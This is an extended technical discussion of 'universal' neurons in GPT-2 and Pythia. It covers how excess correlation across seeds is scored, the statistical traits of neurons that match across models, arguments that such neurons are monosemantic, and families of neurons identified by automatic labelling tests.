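Nandan and colleagues find that 5.71 percent of neurons in GPT-2 small pass a threshold of 0.5, and Gurnee and colleagues find that 4.16 percent do. The two papers define and measure this share differently, so the higher figure does not correct the lower one.

The 5.71 percent is the average size of the four sets that Nandan and colleagues get by scoring each pair of models separately. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.58, 0.53, 0.45 and 0.40 averages 0.49, so it isn't universal by the 2024 definition, but it belongs to two of the four sets and adds half a neuron to their average size. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.62, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.42 averages 0.53, so it counts in full by the 2024 definition but as three quarters of a neuron in the pairwise average. Scoring by pairs gives a higher total because there are more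 neurons just below the threshold than just above it.

This effect is probably small. If a neuron's four scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the share of neurons that pass falls as the threshold rises, as in the table, scoring by pairs would raise that share from 4.16 percent to about 4.4 percent. Most of the difference would then have to come from other sources.

A likely reason for the difference in counts is the sample of text, which is a twentieth as large in the later paper. In a small sample, a single odd document can account for most of the variance of a rarely active neuron. Any neuron in the other model that also responds to that document will then correlate strongly with it, even if the two neurons respond differently to other text. Subtracting the baseline wouldn't remove this effect, because a random mixture gives each neuron only a small weight. Nandan and colleagues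 also use different text, a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts.

The 5.71 percent figure also comes from models three quarters of the way through training. The share was still rising slowly at that point, so the figure is probably slightly lower than it would have been at the end of training.

Scoring by pairs also doesn't determine how many neurons are universal with respect to at least one other model. The share would be 5.71 percent if the four sets were identical and 22.8 percent if they had no members in common. The small gaps between matches in GPT-2 medium suggest that the sets overlap heavily, but their average size can't confirm it.

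### What a missing counterpart means

A low score doesn't show that the other models lack a neuron's feature, since they may spread it over several neurons or mix it with other features. The neuron may also have a reasonable counterpart that falls just short of the threshold, or be active mainly on text that is rare in the sample.

Even a layer in which every neuron fails can hold exactly the same information as a layer in another model. Suppose model b has one neuron for each of four independent and equally strong features, f1 to f4, and model a has these four neurons:

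- n1 = (f1 + f2 + f3 + f4) / 2
- n2 = (f1 + f2 − f3 − f4) / 2
- n3 = (f1 − f2 + f3 − f4) / 2
- n4 = (f1 − f2 − f3 + f4) / 2

Each neuron in model a has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with each neuron in model b. With a baseline of 0.20, the excess correlation is at most 0.30, so none of the neurons is universal. But adding n1 through n4 and dividing by 2 gives f1, and similar sums give the other three features. With adjusted input weights, a later layer could use either set of neurons equally well.

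Researchers looking for shared units have expected something like this. *Rosetta Neurons* assumes that different vision models are likely to express the same concept differently. It also notes that networks usually have more parameters than they need, which suggests that several neurons may jointly represent one concept.

Earlier studies, mostly of vision models, had mixed results on how much separately trained networks share. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues which found that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors. In the example above, likewise, the four neurons of each model span the same four-dimensional space along different axes. They also cite Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), who used a linear map to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, a method called stitching. The stitched networks performed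 almost as well as the originals, so the later layers evidently received most of the information they needed. However, a 2018 study by Wang and others, which Gurnee and colleagues also cite, found very low similarity between networks with different starting weights.

The low count in GPT-2 is compatible with either view, because it concerns only single neurons. Someone who worked out what a non-universal neuron does couldn't expect to find the same neuron in a model trained from another seed. In their preprint, Gurnee and colleagues took the count as evidence against neurons as the unit of analysis for most network behaviour, but they left this conclusion out of the journal version.

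## The statistical traits of universal neurons

Universal neurons also differ from the rest of their layer in their weights and in how their activity is distributed. Gurnee and colleagues computed eight statistics for every neuron in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, four from its behaviour on the 100 million tokens and four from its weights. These statistics require only one trained model, whereas excess correlation requires several. If the two were reliably linked, researchers could use the statistics to look for universal neurons in a single model. The preprint and the journal version report the same results.

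### What each statistic measures

In the table, z is a neuron's pre-activation, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of z over all tokens.

| Statistic | Definition | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | How far below or above zero the neuron usually sits |
| Skew | E[(z − μ)³] / s³ | Whether extreme values lie mostly on one side |
| Kurtosis | E[(z − μ)⁴] / s⁴ | How much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values |
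| Activation frequency | Share of tokens with an activation above zero | How often the neuron is active |
| Input bias | b_in | How strong an input the neuron needs to become active |
| Weight penalty | ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖² | How much the neuron costs in training |
| Input-output cosine | cos(w_in, w_out) | Whether the neuron writes in the direction it reads |
| Vocabulary kurtosis | Kurtosis of the cosines between w_out and each token's output vector | Whether the neuron's direct effect falls on a few tokens |

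Skew and kurtosis are computed on the pre-activation, which makes them much more informative than if they were computed on the activation. The GeLU flattens negative values, so it can produce heavy tails on its own. For example, if a pre-activation has a Gaussian distribution, with a kurtosis of 3, and is above zero on 1 percent of tokens, setting its negative values to zero would give an activation with a kurtosis of about 450. High kurtosis before the GeLU can't be caused by this effect, so it must come from the input that the neuron reads.

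The model's last step compares the final residual stream with one vector for each of the 50,257 tokens. Vocabulary kurtosis is the kurtosis of the cosines between a neuron's output weights and these vectors. If the output weights pointed in a random direction, most of the cosines would be tiny and their distribution would be roughly Gaussian. If 100 tokens had cosines ten standard deviations above the rest, the kurtosis would be about 17. Vocabulary kurtosis measures only a neuron's direct effect on the prediction, and neurons in early layers may act mostly through later layers.

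GPT-2's normalizing step includes a learned scale and offset for each coordinate, which Gurnee and colleagues merge into the input weights and bias before analyzing them. The bias they report is the total constant in the pre-activation, not the value stored in the model file. The weight penalty also differs somewhat from the one in training, which used the stored weights. All neurons in a layer share the same scale and offset, so merging probably affects the neurons' ranking less than their absolute values.

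### Skew and kurtosis of a rarely active unit

Consider a unit that has a value of 1 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.01 and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so its standard deviation is about 0.0995. The value 1 is 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, and the value 0 is 0.10 below it. Averaging the third and fourth powers of these distances gives

skew ≈ 0.01 × 9.95³ − 0.99 × 0.10³ ≈ 9.8

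kurtosis ≈ 0.01 × 9.95⁴ + 0.99 × 0.10⁴ ≈ 98

A Gaussian variable has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Nearly all of the unit's skew and kurtosis come from the 1 percent of tokens that activate it. Neither value depends on the size of the jump, so a unit that went from 0 to 50 would have the same skew and kurtosis.

A real pre-activation also varies on the other 99 percent of tokens. The next table shows the same unit with Gaussian background variation added, and gives the size of the jump in standard deviations of that background.

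| Size of the jump | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 26.5 |
| No background | 9.8 | 98 |

A rare feature therefore produces high kurtosis only if it moves the neuron's activation far from its background values. A neuron with a kurtosis close to 3 may still respond modestly to a rare feature.

### Universal neurons compared with their layer

For each of the eight statistics, Gurnee and colleagues report a universal neuron's percentile among all the neurons in its layer. This puts the statistics on one scale, although a cosine can't exceed 1 and a kurtosis can run into the hundreds. It also removes differences between layers. If universal neurons were mostly in early layers, for example, and all neurons in early layers had low activation frequencies, a comparison of raw values would wrongly suggest that low frequency was a trait of universal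 neurons in particular.

If a statistic had nothing to do with universality, the percentiles of universal neurons would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. They are not. In all three models, universal neurons tend to have

- a large weight penalty;
- a strongly negative bias and mean pre-activation, and a low activation frequency;
- very high skew and kurtosis;
- high vocabulary kurtosis and a high input-output cosine.

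Percentiles don't show how large these differences are. The 99th percentile for kurtosis could be 5 in one layer and 500 in another. So the paper also plots the raw values of most of the statistics, layer by layer, for GPT-2 medium.

Non-universal neurons usually have a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports similar figures for GPT-2, with a skew very close to 0 and a kurtosis of 3.7 to 3.9 on two text datasets. However, the units it plots are all numbered below 768, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, so they may not be feed-forward neurons.

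A universal neuron usually has a negative pre-activation and occasionally a very positive one. Gurnee and colleagues would expect this pattern from a monosemantic neuron, which should be active only when its one feature is present.

### How the traits fit together

Some of these traits are linked by definition. The mean pre-activation equals w_in · E[x] + b_in, where E[x] is the average input, so a strongly negative bias tends to produce a negative mean. A lower mean lowers the activation frequency, unless the shape of the distribution also changes.

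Changing a neuron's bias shifts the distribution of its pre-activations without altering the shape, so skew and kurtosis stay the same. A neuron with a Gaussian pre-activation and a mean 2.33 standard deviations below zero would be active on only 1 percent of tokens, but its kurtosis would still be 3. Universal neurons have both a high threshold and input weights along a direction in which the residual stream occasionally takes very large values.

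Suppose a neuron's pre-activation has background variation with a standard deviation of 1, a feature adds 10 to it on 1 percent of tokens, and the bias is −4. Without the feature, the pre-activation averages −4 and rises above zero on about 3 tokens in 100,000. With the feature, it averages 6 and is almost always positive. The neuron is therefore active on about 1 percent of tokens, and its kurtosis is 26.5, as in the table. If the bias were 0, the kurtosis would be the same, but the neuron would be active on about half of all tokens.

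Large input weights make this switch cleaner. Dividing the neuron's input weights and bias by 10 wouldn't change its activation frequency, skew or kurtosis. But its typical pre-activations would be −0.4 without the feature and 0.6 with it, which the GeLU turns into about −0.14 and 0.44, compared with almost exactly 0 and 6 for the original neuron. Larger output weights could make up for the weaker signal, but they would also amplify the unwanted −0.14.

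These models were trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if reducing the prediction error keeps pushing it back up. A rarely active neuron with large weights gets nearly all of this push from the few tokens on which it is active, so it must be quite useful there. Gurnee and colleagues infer from the large weights that universal neurons are important to the model. This is plausible, but weight size alone is a poor guide to which neurons are worth studying. The researchers found most of GPT-2 medium's largest-weight neurons, such as those for the start token, "relatively uninteresting".

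The near-Gaussian shape of the other neurons would be expected if each added up many small, independent contributions. Adding k independent units like the one above, each active on 1 percent of tokens, divides the skew by √k and the part of the kurtosis above 3 by k. The kurtosis falls from 98 for one unit to about 50 for two, about 12.5 for ten and about 4 for a hundred. Since it is still high for two units, high kurtosis doesn't prove that a neuron responds to only one feature.

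### Does the score favour rarely active neurons?

The way the score works might partly explain why universal neurons have heavy tails. The rotated baseline uses random mixtures of neurons, which are close to Gaussian even if the neurons aren't. If a layer had 4,096 independent neurons of equal variance, each with a kurtosis of 98, a typical mixture would have a kurtosis of about 3.07, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

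A heavy-tailed variable can't correlate strongly with a Gaussian one, because their distributions have different shapes. For a unit that is on for a fraction p of tokens and off otherwise, the highest possible correlation with a Gaussian variable is

φ(t) / √(p(1 − p))

where φ is the standard normal density and t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p.

| Share of tokens on which the unit is on | Highest possible correlation with a Gaussian |
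|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 |

The baseline of a unit that is on for 1 percent of tokens can therefore hardly exceed 0.27, so an average best match just over 0.77 is always enough for it to count as universal. The baseline of a neuron with near-Gaussian activations has no such limit. If the neuron follows a pattern shared across the whole layer, its baseline can be so high that even a perfect match wouldn't make it universal.

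This comes from reasoning about idealised units, not from an experiment. Part of the effect is intentional. A near-Gaussian neuron that follows no such pattern can still pass easily.

The other part of the score, the best match, can be lower for rarely active neurons because the same number of mismatched tokens reduces their correlation much more. Suppose a neuron is active on 1 percent of tokens, and its counterpart is active on those tokens and another 1 percent of all tokens. Their correlation is 0.70. If the neuron is instead active on half of all tokens, and its counterpart is active on those and another 1 percent, the correlation is 0.98.

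*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* tests parts of this question. It pairs neurons that are each other's best match, without subtracting a rotated baseline. Even so, the matched neurons in Pythia have a higher average pre-activation kurtosis than the others, whose average is close to the Gaussian value. The same is true of OpenCLIP, a family of image models. Vocabulary kurtosis shows a similar split in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. The rotated baseline therefore can't be the only reason that matched neurons have heavy tails, although this method still relies on correlation.

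The paper's shuffling test preserves each neuron's distribution of activations, yet only about 20 to 100 matches remain for each pair of models. Without shuffling, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have 2,672 matches. Heavy tails alone therefore create few matches, but they could still make it easier to match neurons that respond to the same text, which shuffling can't test.

A simulation in the same paper suggests that heavy tails aren't necessary for a match. Its two artificial networks share the same Gaussian features, and each neuron combines one main feature with random interference from others. The matching procedure still finds pairs, and their number grows with network size as the paper's theory predicts. So correlation can identify the counterpart of a near-Gaussian neuron if one shared feature dominates both neurons.

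A more direct test would compare universal and non-universal neurons with the same kurtosis, or build the baseline from mixtures of only a few neurons, which would have heavier tails. Neither paper reports such a test. The evidence suggests that the link between universality and heavy tails is real, but the score may make it look stronger than it is.

### From groups to single neurons

These findings describe groups of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues don't test how well the traits predict whether an individual neuron is universal, and such predictions are difficult because universal neurons are rare.

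Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of the universal neurons in GPT-2 medium were in the top 5 percent of their layer for kurtosis. The top 5 percent contains about 4,915 neurons, of which about 1,000 would be universal. About four in five neurons in this group would therefore be non-universal, even though universal neurons would be 16 times as likely as neurons in general to be in it.

Group averages can also be misleading. If 99 neurons have a kurtosis of 3 and one has a kurtosis of 303, the average is 6. The kurtosis results in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* are averages, so they don't show how many of the matched neurons have heavy tails. Gurnee and colleagues plot distributions, which are more informative, but don't calculate an error rate from them.

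One could fit a rule that predicts universality from these traits to one model's neurons, then count its errors on another model's, to test whether the traits can identify universal neurons without comparing several models. Using all eight statistics might work only somewhat better than using the best single one, because several measure nearly the same thing.

### Neurons that are almost always active

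Neurons at the other extreme are active on most tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found an unexpectedly strong relationship between a neuron's activation frequency and its input-output cosine. In almost all neurons that activate very frequently, the input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, and they have low excess correlations, so they are rarely universal. The preprint lists the pattern under "Additional Mysteries", the journal version moves it to an appendix with the same heading, and neither explains it.

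A neuron's input and output weights are both directions in the residual stream, so the sign of their cosine similarity indicates whether the neuron adds more of what it detects (positive) or removes some of it (negative). In GPT-2 medium, two random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a strongly negative value isn't due to chance.

The cosine between a neuron's input and output weights is rarely above about 0.8 or below about −0.8. If the cosine is −0.8 and the output weights have length 1, their component directly opposite the input weights has length 0.8, and their perpendicular component has length 0.6, so even the most extreme neurons write something other than the reverse of the direction they read.

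These neurons lower the typical cosine in early layers, so a universal neuron there could have a high percentile even if its cosine is near zero. A high percentile therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron amplifies what it detects.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the 2024 paper doesn't interpret its cosines. They call neurons that reduce the direction they read "depletion neurons" and those that strengthen it "enrichment neurons". They studied 12 newer models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Neurons in these models are gated, meaning each one reads the residual stream with two sets of input weights and multiplies the results.

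In all 12 models, enrichment is most common in the early-middle layers, and the last layers tend towards depletion. This is nearly the reverse of GPT-2, where the strongly negative cosines are mostly in the early layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models are organised quite differently internally, but these models also differ from GPT-2 in size and training data, so gating may not be the cause. The newer models also have few cosines close to 1 or −1, which the two researchers take to mean that neurons usually add new but related information instead of just repeating or erasing what they read. They suggest that depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed for predicting the next token, but they haven't yet tested this with ablation. Their study doesn't compare models trained from different seeds, so it doesn't explain why frequently active neurons are rarely universal.

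One possible reason is that such neurons are nearly linear. The GeLU barely changes large positive values, so a neuron whose pre-activation is almost always well above zero outputs it nearly unchanged. A group of these neurons would behave much like the linear network of Brown and colleagues, where rotating the neurons needn't change the output. The rotation wouldn't change the total weight penalty either, so training would do little to favor one set of neurons over another, and different seeds could end up with different mixtures. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the opposite directions of the input and output weights.

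## The argument that shared neurons are more interpretable

Gurnee and colleagues searched for universal neurons because they expected such neurons to be monosemantic more often than others. The preprint presents this only as a hypothesis, but the journal version adds an appendix with two short arguments for it. One is based on the importance of features, and the other on the low odds that two networks mix the same features by coincidence.

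Both arguments support the claim that shared neurons are monosemantic, but a neuron that responds to exactly one feature is easy to interpret only if people can recognise the feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and might learn an important chemical structure that nobody understands yet. Most features of English text are probably more familiar than that, but it is still an assumption that people can recognise them.

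### The argument from importance

This argument has three premises:

1. Features that matter a lot for prediction get neurons of their own.
2. Models trained on the same data have the same important features.
3. Monosemantic neurons mainly represent important features.

If all three are true, each model should have monosemantic neurons for roughly the same features, so monosemantic neurons should be universal, meaning that they match across seeds. Gurnee and colleagues need the converse, that universal neurons are monosemantic. This also requires that polysemantic neurons rarely match, which the argument from coincidence is meant to show.

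The first premise comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which trains small networks on features that the researchers have ranked by importance. In the example with five features and two dimensions, when features are common, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and ignores the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, the four most important share the two dimensions in opposite pairs. At 90 percent, all five share the space. The example therefore supports the premise least when features are rare, as most features of language are. Other toy models support it better. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes work by Scherlis and others in which the most important features had their own dimensions, less important ones shared dimensions, and some were not represented.

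A feature can also have its own dimension without having its own neuron. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with two features stored along two perpendicular neuron axes. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features are still perpendicular and no information is lost. The nonlinear function in GPT-2's feed-forward layers makes such rotations less likely but doesn't rule them out. The survey also cites a proof by Lecomte and others that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with more neurons than features.

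*Toy Models of Superposition* says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Still, the premise has some support from trained networks. According to the survey, the 2023 search for features in language models found dedicated neurons for high-level features in the middle layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes that different animals, and even different species, have visual cells with strikingly similar responses, including cells selective for faces. It takes this as a sign that some prominent features reliably get dedicated neurons. Nandan and colleagues also found that switching off universal neurons in GPT-2 changes the predictions far more than switching off the rest. This links universality to importance but not to monosemanticity, since switching off a neuron that represents two important features would also change the predictions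 a lot.

The second premise is easier to defend, because the models share their training text and objective. It could still fail for features that can substitute for each other. One model might detect German from common German words and another from letters with umlauts, and adding the other's feature would improve neither model much. But both features occur in mostly the same passages, so neurons for them would still correlate.

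If the third premise is false, some monosemantic neurons represent minor features. These may have no counterparts in the other models, and a search for universal neurons would then miss them. This wouldn't make the universal neurons any less monosemantic.

The argument can also be circular, depending on how "feature" is defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* tentatively defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. By that definition, a neuron that reappears in every large network represents a feature almost automatically, and its recurrence is little evidence of whether a person would find it meaningful.

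### The argument from coincidence

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a polysemantic neuron is unlikely to be universal. If unrelated features have roughly similar chances of ending up in any given neuron, two networks are very unlikely to combine the same several features in one neuron. They are much more likely to each have a neuron for the same single feature.

The appendix gives no numbers, but a simple model shows the size of the effect. Take a layer of 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, that represents 1,000 features. Each neuron responds to exactly k of them, and every set of k features is equally likely. For a neuron in model a, the expected number of neurons with the same set in one layer of model b is

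3,072 / C(1000, k)

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from 1,000. The last column below gives the chance of at least one exact match in each of four other models, if all the runs are independent.

| Features per neuron | Possible sets | Expected matches in one model | Chance of a match in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 83% |
| 2 | 499,500 | 0.006 | 1 in 700 million |
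| 3 | 166,167,000 | 0.00002 | 1 in 10¹⁹ |

Going from one feature to two divides the expected number of matches by about 500, however wide the layer is.

The model also shows why several seeds are better than two. If all 3,072 neurons in a layer of model a each had two features, about 19 of them would have an exact match in model b by chance, but almost certainly none would have a match in all four models. The actual search covers every layer, which makes chance matches more likely. If all 12 layers of GPT-2 small drew on the same 1,000 features, the expected number of matches for a two-feature neuron would rise from 0.006 to about 0.07 per model.

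A neuron can also pass with a partial match. If two neurons each respond to four equally strong, independent features and share three of them, their correlation is 0.75, which is enough to pass when the baseline is 0.20. The expected number of neurons in a layer that share at least three of four features with a given neuron is about 0.0003, compared with 0.00000007 for all four. Partial matches are therefore thousands of times more common than exact ones, but still rare.

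Neurons that respond more strongly to some features than to others are a bigger problem, because a neuron's strongest activations dominate its correlations with neurons in other models. The coincidence argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a universal neuron's strongest responses usually have a single cause.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* gives a version of the argument that allows features to differ in strength. It shows that if each model mixes its weaker features at random, the chance correlation between two such mixes shrinks as the number of available features grows. With 1,000 equally strong features, this correlation would typically be about 0.03, and the highest among 3,072 neurons would be about 0.11, still far below the threshold.

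### Features that occur together

All these calculations assume that each model mixes its features independently. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* relies on a similar assumption, which it calls testable but not provable in general. It also notes that its mathematics treats features as independent, whereas real features tend to occur together. Every model is trained on the same text, so the same features occur together in every run, and training might put them in the same neuron each time.

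Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that such patterns can shape how a network stores features. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text, and trained small networks to compress and reconstruct these records. Words that often appeared together ended up with overlapping directions, so that "December" helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas". Related words formed clear clusters when the records were compressed into 200 numbers. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers, but clear clusters reappeared with weight decay, which was also used to train the GPT-2 models.

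If each feature in the simple model could share a neuron only with one of its 10 closest companions, there would be about 5,000 possible pairs instead of 499,500. A two-feature neuron would then have an average of 0.6 matches in a layer of another model, and its chance of a match in all four other models would rise from 1 in 700 million to about 4 percent.

One reply is that Prieto and colleagues studied directions, not neurons. The compressed layer in their networks is linear, so its individual units have no special role, and two features with overlapping directions there needn't share a neuron in GPT-2. The other reply is that features that occur together are usually related in meaning. A neuron for December and Christmas isn't polysemantic in the usual sense, because an observer could reasonably describe it as a neuron for the end of the year, which would be too coarse but not wrong.

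The second reply doesn't cover every case. For instance, web pages often end with a copyright notice next to links to social networks. The two have little in common except their position on the page, but in every model trained on web text, a single neuron might respond to both. Such a neuron would be universal and polysemantic, the combination the coincidence argument is supposed to rule out.

### Neurons that recur because the models share a design

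The models also share an architecture. Every GPT-2 model receives token positions in the same form, and every sequence in the 2024 study begins with the same start token. Some neurons could recur because of this common design rather than anything in the language.

Besides the many start-token neurons, Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons that track a token's position, mostly in the first three layers. GPT-2's design doesn't strictly require position neurons because, as the researchers point out, the model could have learned the same outputs directly in the vectors that encode position. But the design makes position available to every model from the first layer on, so it is unsurprising that several runs use it in similar ways.

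Neurons that depend only on position don't contradict the hypothesis, since they are easy to interpret. But they show that an interpretable neuron may reveal nothing about what a text says. Someone looking for neurons that respond to content would have to remove the position neurons separately, for example by checking how well position alone predicts each neuron's activation, because the rotated baseline doesn't reliably exclude them.

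### Interpretable neurons in only one run

A neuron can have a clear meaning but no counterpart in other models, and the simple model predicts this when there are many features. With 10,000 features instead of 1,000, a neuron with a single feature has only 0.3 expected matches in a layer of another model, and its chance of a match in all four other models falls from 83 percent to 0.5 percent. Nearly all monosemantic neurons would then fail the test. The argument from importance helps here, because important features would get their own neurons far more often than a random draw suggests.

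One possible reply is that some neurons without a counterpart only look monosemantic. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports a small test of this on the larger model Pythia-6.9B. The researchers chose two neurons from the same layer, one with a counterpart in another model and one without. A language model had labelled the strongest activations of both as JavaScript. The researchers used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in six programming languages, taking the highest-scoring functions until they had as much code as the collection contained in JavaScript.

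The neuron with a counterpart selected almost exactly the right functions, with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of selected items that are correct with the share of correct items that are selected, and 1 is perfect. The neuron without a counterpart scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection, and also responded to PHP and other web code. The two neurons had looked similar in their strongest activations on general text. But this is a single pair, chosen by a rule that favoured strongly active neurons, so it can't show how often neurons without a counterpart are less specific than they seem.

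### Universality as a filter

Whether or not the arguments are right, they suggest a procedure:

1. Train several models that differ only in their seed.
2. Run them on the same text and compute each neuron's excess correlation.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest scores, or those above a threshold.
4. Inspect these neurons to find out what they respond to and do.

The first three steps of the filter need no labels, and nobody has to decide in advance which features to look for. Gurnee and others' 2023 search used probing, which tests whether a few neurons can predict a labelled property of the text. Probing can find only features that someone has thought of and labelled. The fourth step of the filter also uses labels and human judgment, but only for the selected neurons, about 1 in 80 in GPT-2 medium.

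Ranking neurons by weight or kurtosis needs no labels either, and requires only one model. The table compares the approximate resources needed for GPT-2 medium, excluding training.

| Ranking by | Trained models | Text | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | 1 | None | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Pre-activation kurtosis | 1 | 100 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Excess correlation | 5 | 100 million tokens | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

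Computing excess correlation takes about 200 times as much arithmetic as computing kurtosis, but training the extra models takes far more. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running a model. If each run used 300 billion tokens, as the Pythia runs did, four extra runs would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ multiplications, over 150 times as much as the comparison. The filter is therefore practical mainly where someone has already trained suitable models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* avoids new training runs by comparing existing models from different families, but those models differ in much more than the seed.

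The rankings that need less compute also have weaknesses. Ranking by weight favours start-token neurons, although it also led Gurnee and colleagues to a neuron that seems to regulate the model's confidence. Ranking by kurtosis can select a neuron with two rare features. Comparing models would expose such a neuron if different seeds pair features differently, and this is the main benefit of the extra models. Gerstner and Schütze interpret single neurons from one model's weights. They describe their method as simple and efficient but limited in scope, and recommend it as a complement to other methods.

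No published test seems to compare excess correlation directly with kurtosis as a way to find interpretable neurons. One could take the top 1,000 neurons by each measure, mix them, and have people judge how interpretable each neuron is without knowing which measure selected it. If kurtosis did as well as excess correlation, there would be little reason to train five models just to find interpretable neurons.

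### How good the selection is, and how much it misses

A filter for interpretable neurons has high precision if most of the neurons it selects are interpretable, and high recall if it selects most of the interpretable neurons. The argument from coincidence concerns precision because it is about excluding polysemantic neurons, while the argument from importance concerns recall because it is about whether monosemantic neurons have counterparts in other models.

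The next table uses invented figures to show how far the two can diverge. In it, "recurs" means that a neuron passes the universality test.

| Monosemantic share of all neurons | Monosemantic neurons that recur | Polysemantic neurons that recur | Universal share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 1.09% | 92% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.90% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.05% | 95% | 2% |

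If 10 percent of neurons are monosemantic, raising the rate at which polysemantic neurons recur from 0.1 to 1 percent cuts precision from 92 to 53 percent. Because polysemantic neurons would be so numerous, even a small tendency to mix the same features in every run could make the filter much less precise. The share of neurons that are universal hardly distinguishes a model in which 10 percent of neurons are monosemantic from one in which half are, so the 1.27 percent share in GPT-2 medium isn't enough to determine how many of its neurons are interpretable.

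A precision of 95 percent is also much less impressive if half of all neurons are monosemantic than if one in ten is. Estimates of this base rate differ. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), 50 randomly sampled neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger language model, typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Other researchers argued in 2026 that most neurons are interpretable.

Judging precision requires inspecting neurons that failed the test as well as those that passed. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* does this for image models. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. They used five sets of 100 neurons with counterparts and five sets of 100 without. GPT-5.4 judged neurons with counterparts monosemantic more often. Showing more images lowered the rate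 for both groups, but the gap stayed about the same from 2 to 50 images. The method can't detect a second feature that activates a neuron more weakly, and the paper doesn't repeat this test on language models.

Estimating the test's recall requires a random sample of the neurons that failed it. If inspectors looked at a random 500 of the 97,051 non-universal neurons in GPT-2 medium and found 50 of them interpretable, about 9,700 interpretable neurons would have failed the test. Even if all 1,253 universal neurons were interpretable, the test would have found only about 11 percent of the interpretable neurons. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons, but they don't report a comparable sample of the others.

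## What the universal neurons respond to and do

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and grouped those that behaved alike. They then wrote several hundred automatic tests to label neurons in bulk. Most of their examples come from GPT-2 medium, whose layers they number from 0 to 23.

### How the tests work

Each test gives every token in the text a yes-or-no label. Some labels depend only on the token, such as whether it contains a digit or is all in capitals. Others come from spaCy, a software package that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles. The test then measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label accounts for:

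reduction in variance = 1 − [(1 − β) Var(v | y = 0) + β Var(v | y = 1)] / Var(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is 1 for tokens with the label and 0 for the rest, and β is the share of tokens with the label. The result is 1 if the label fully determines the activation, and 0 if tokens with and without the label have the same average activation. According to the journal version, regression trees, a common prediction method, use the same quantity to decide how to split their data.

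Suppose a text has ten tokens, two of which are years. A neuron has activations of 4 and 6 on the years, 1 on four of the other tokens and 0 on the remaining four. The variance is 3.64 over all ten tokens, 1 over the years and 0.25 over the rest. For the label "is a year", the reduction in variance is therefore

1 − (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1) / 3.64 = 0.89

If two of the tokens with an activation of 0 are numbers but not years, the broader label "contains a digit" scores only 0.22. The label with the highest score is therefore the better description, but only among the labels someone has written. The paper gives no minimum score that a label must reach.

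For a yes-or-no label, the reduction in variance equals the squared Pearson correlation between the label and the activation. Strong activations therefore dominate this score, as they do excess correlation, so a neuron with a high score may also respond more weakly to something else.

### Families of neurons

| Family | Example | Usual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | Active on "on" | 0–1 |
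| Alphabet | Active on one letter, and more weakly on tokens that begin with it | Not given separately |
| Previous-token | Active if the preceding token contains a comma | 4–6 |
| Position | Activation depends on the token's place in the sequence | 0–2 |
| Syntax | Active on negation | Throughout |
| Topic | Active on places in Canada | Not given |

Single-token neurons, which the paper calls unigram neurons, are the most common family. A common word often has four tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, because a capital letter or a preceding space makes a different token. The same letters can also be part of a longer word, like the "an" in "anagram" or "Gigantism". Some neurons respond similarly to all these uses of the same letters, while others respond more strongly to one of them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the vector GPT-2 assigns to each token doesn't hold all the information the model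 needs about it, and that early neurons add the rest.

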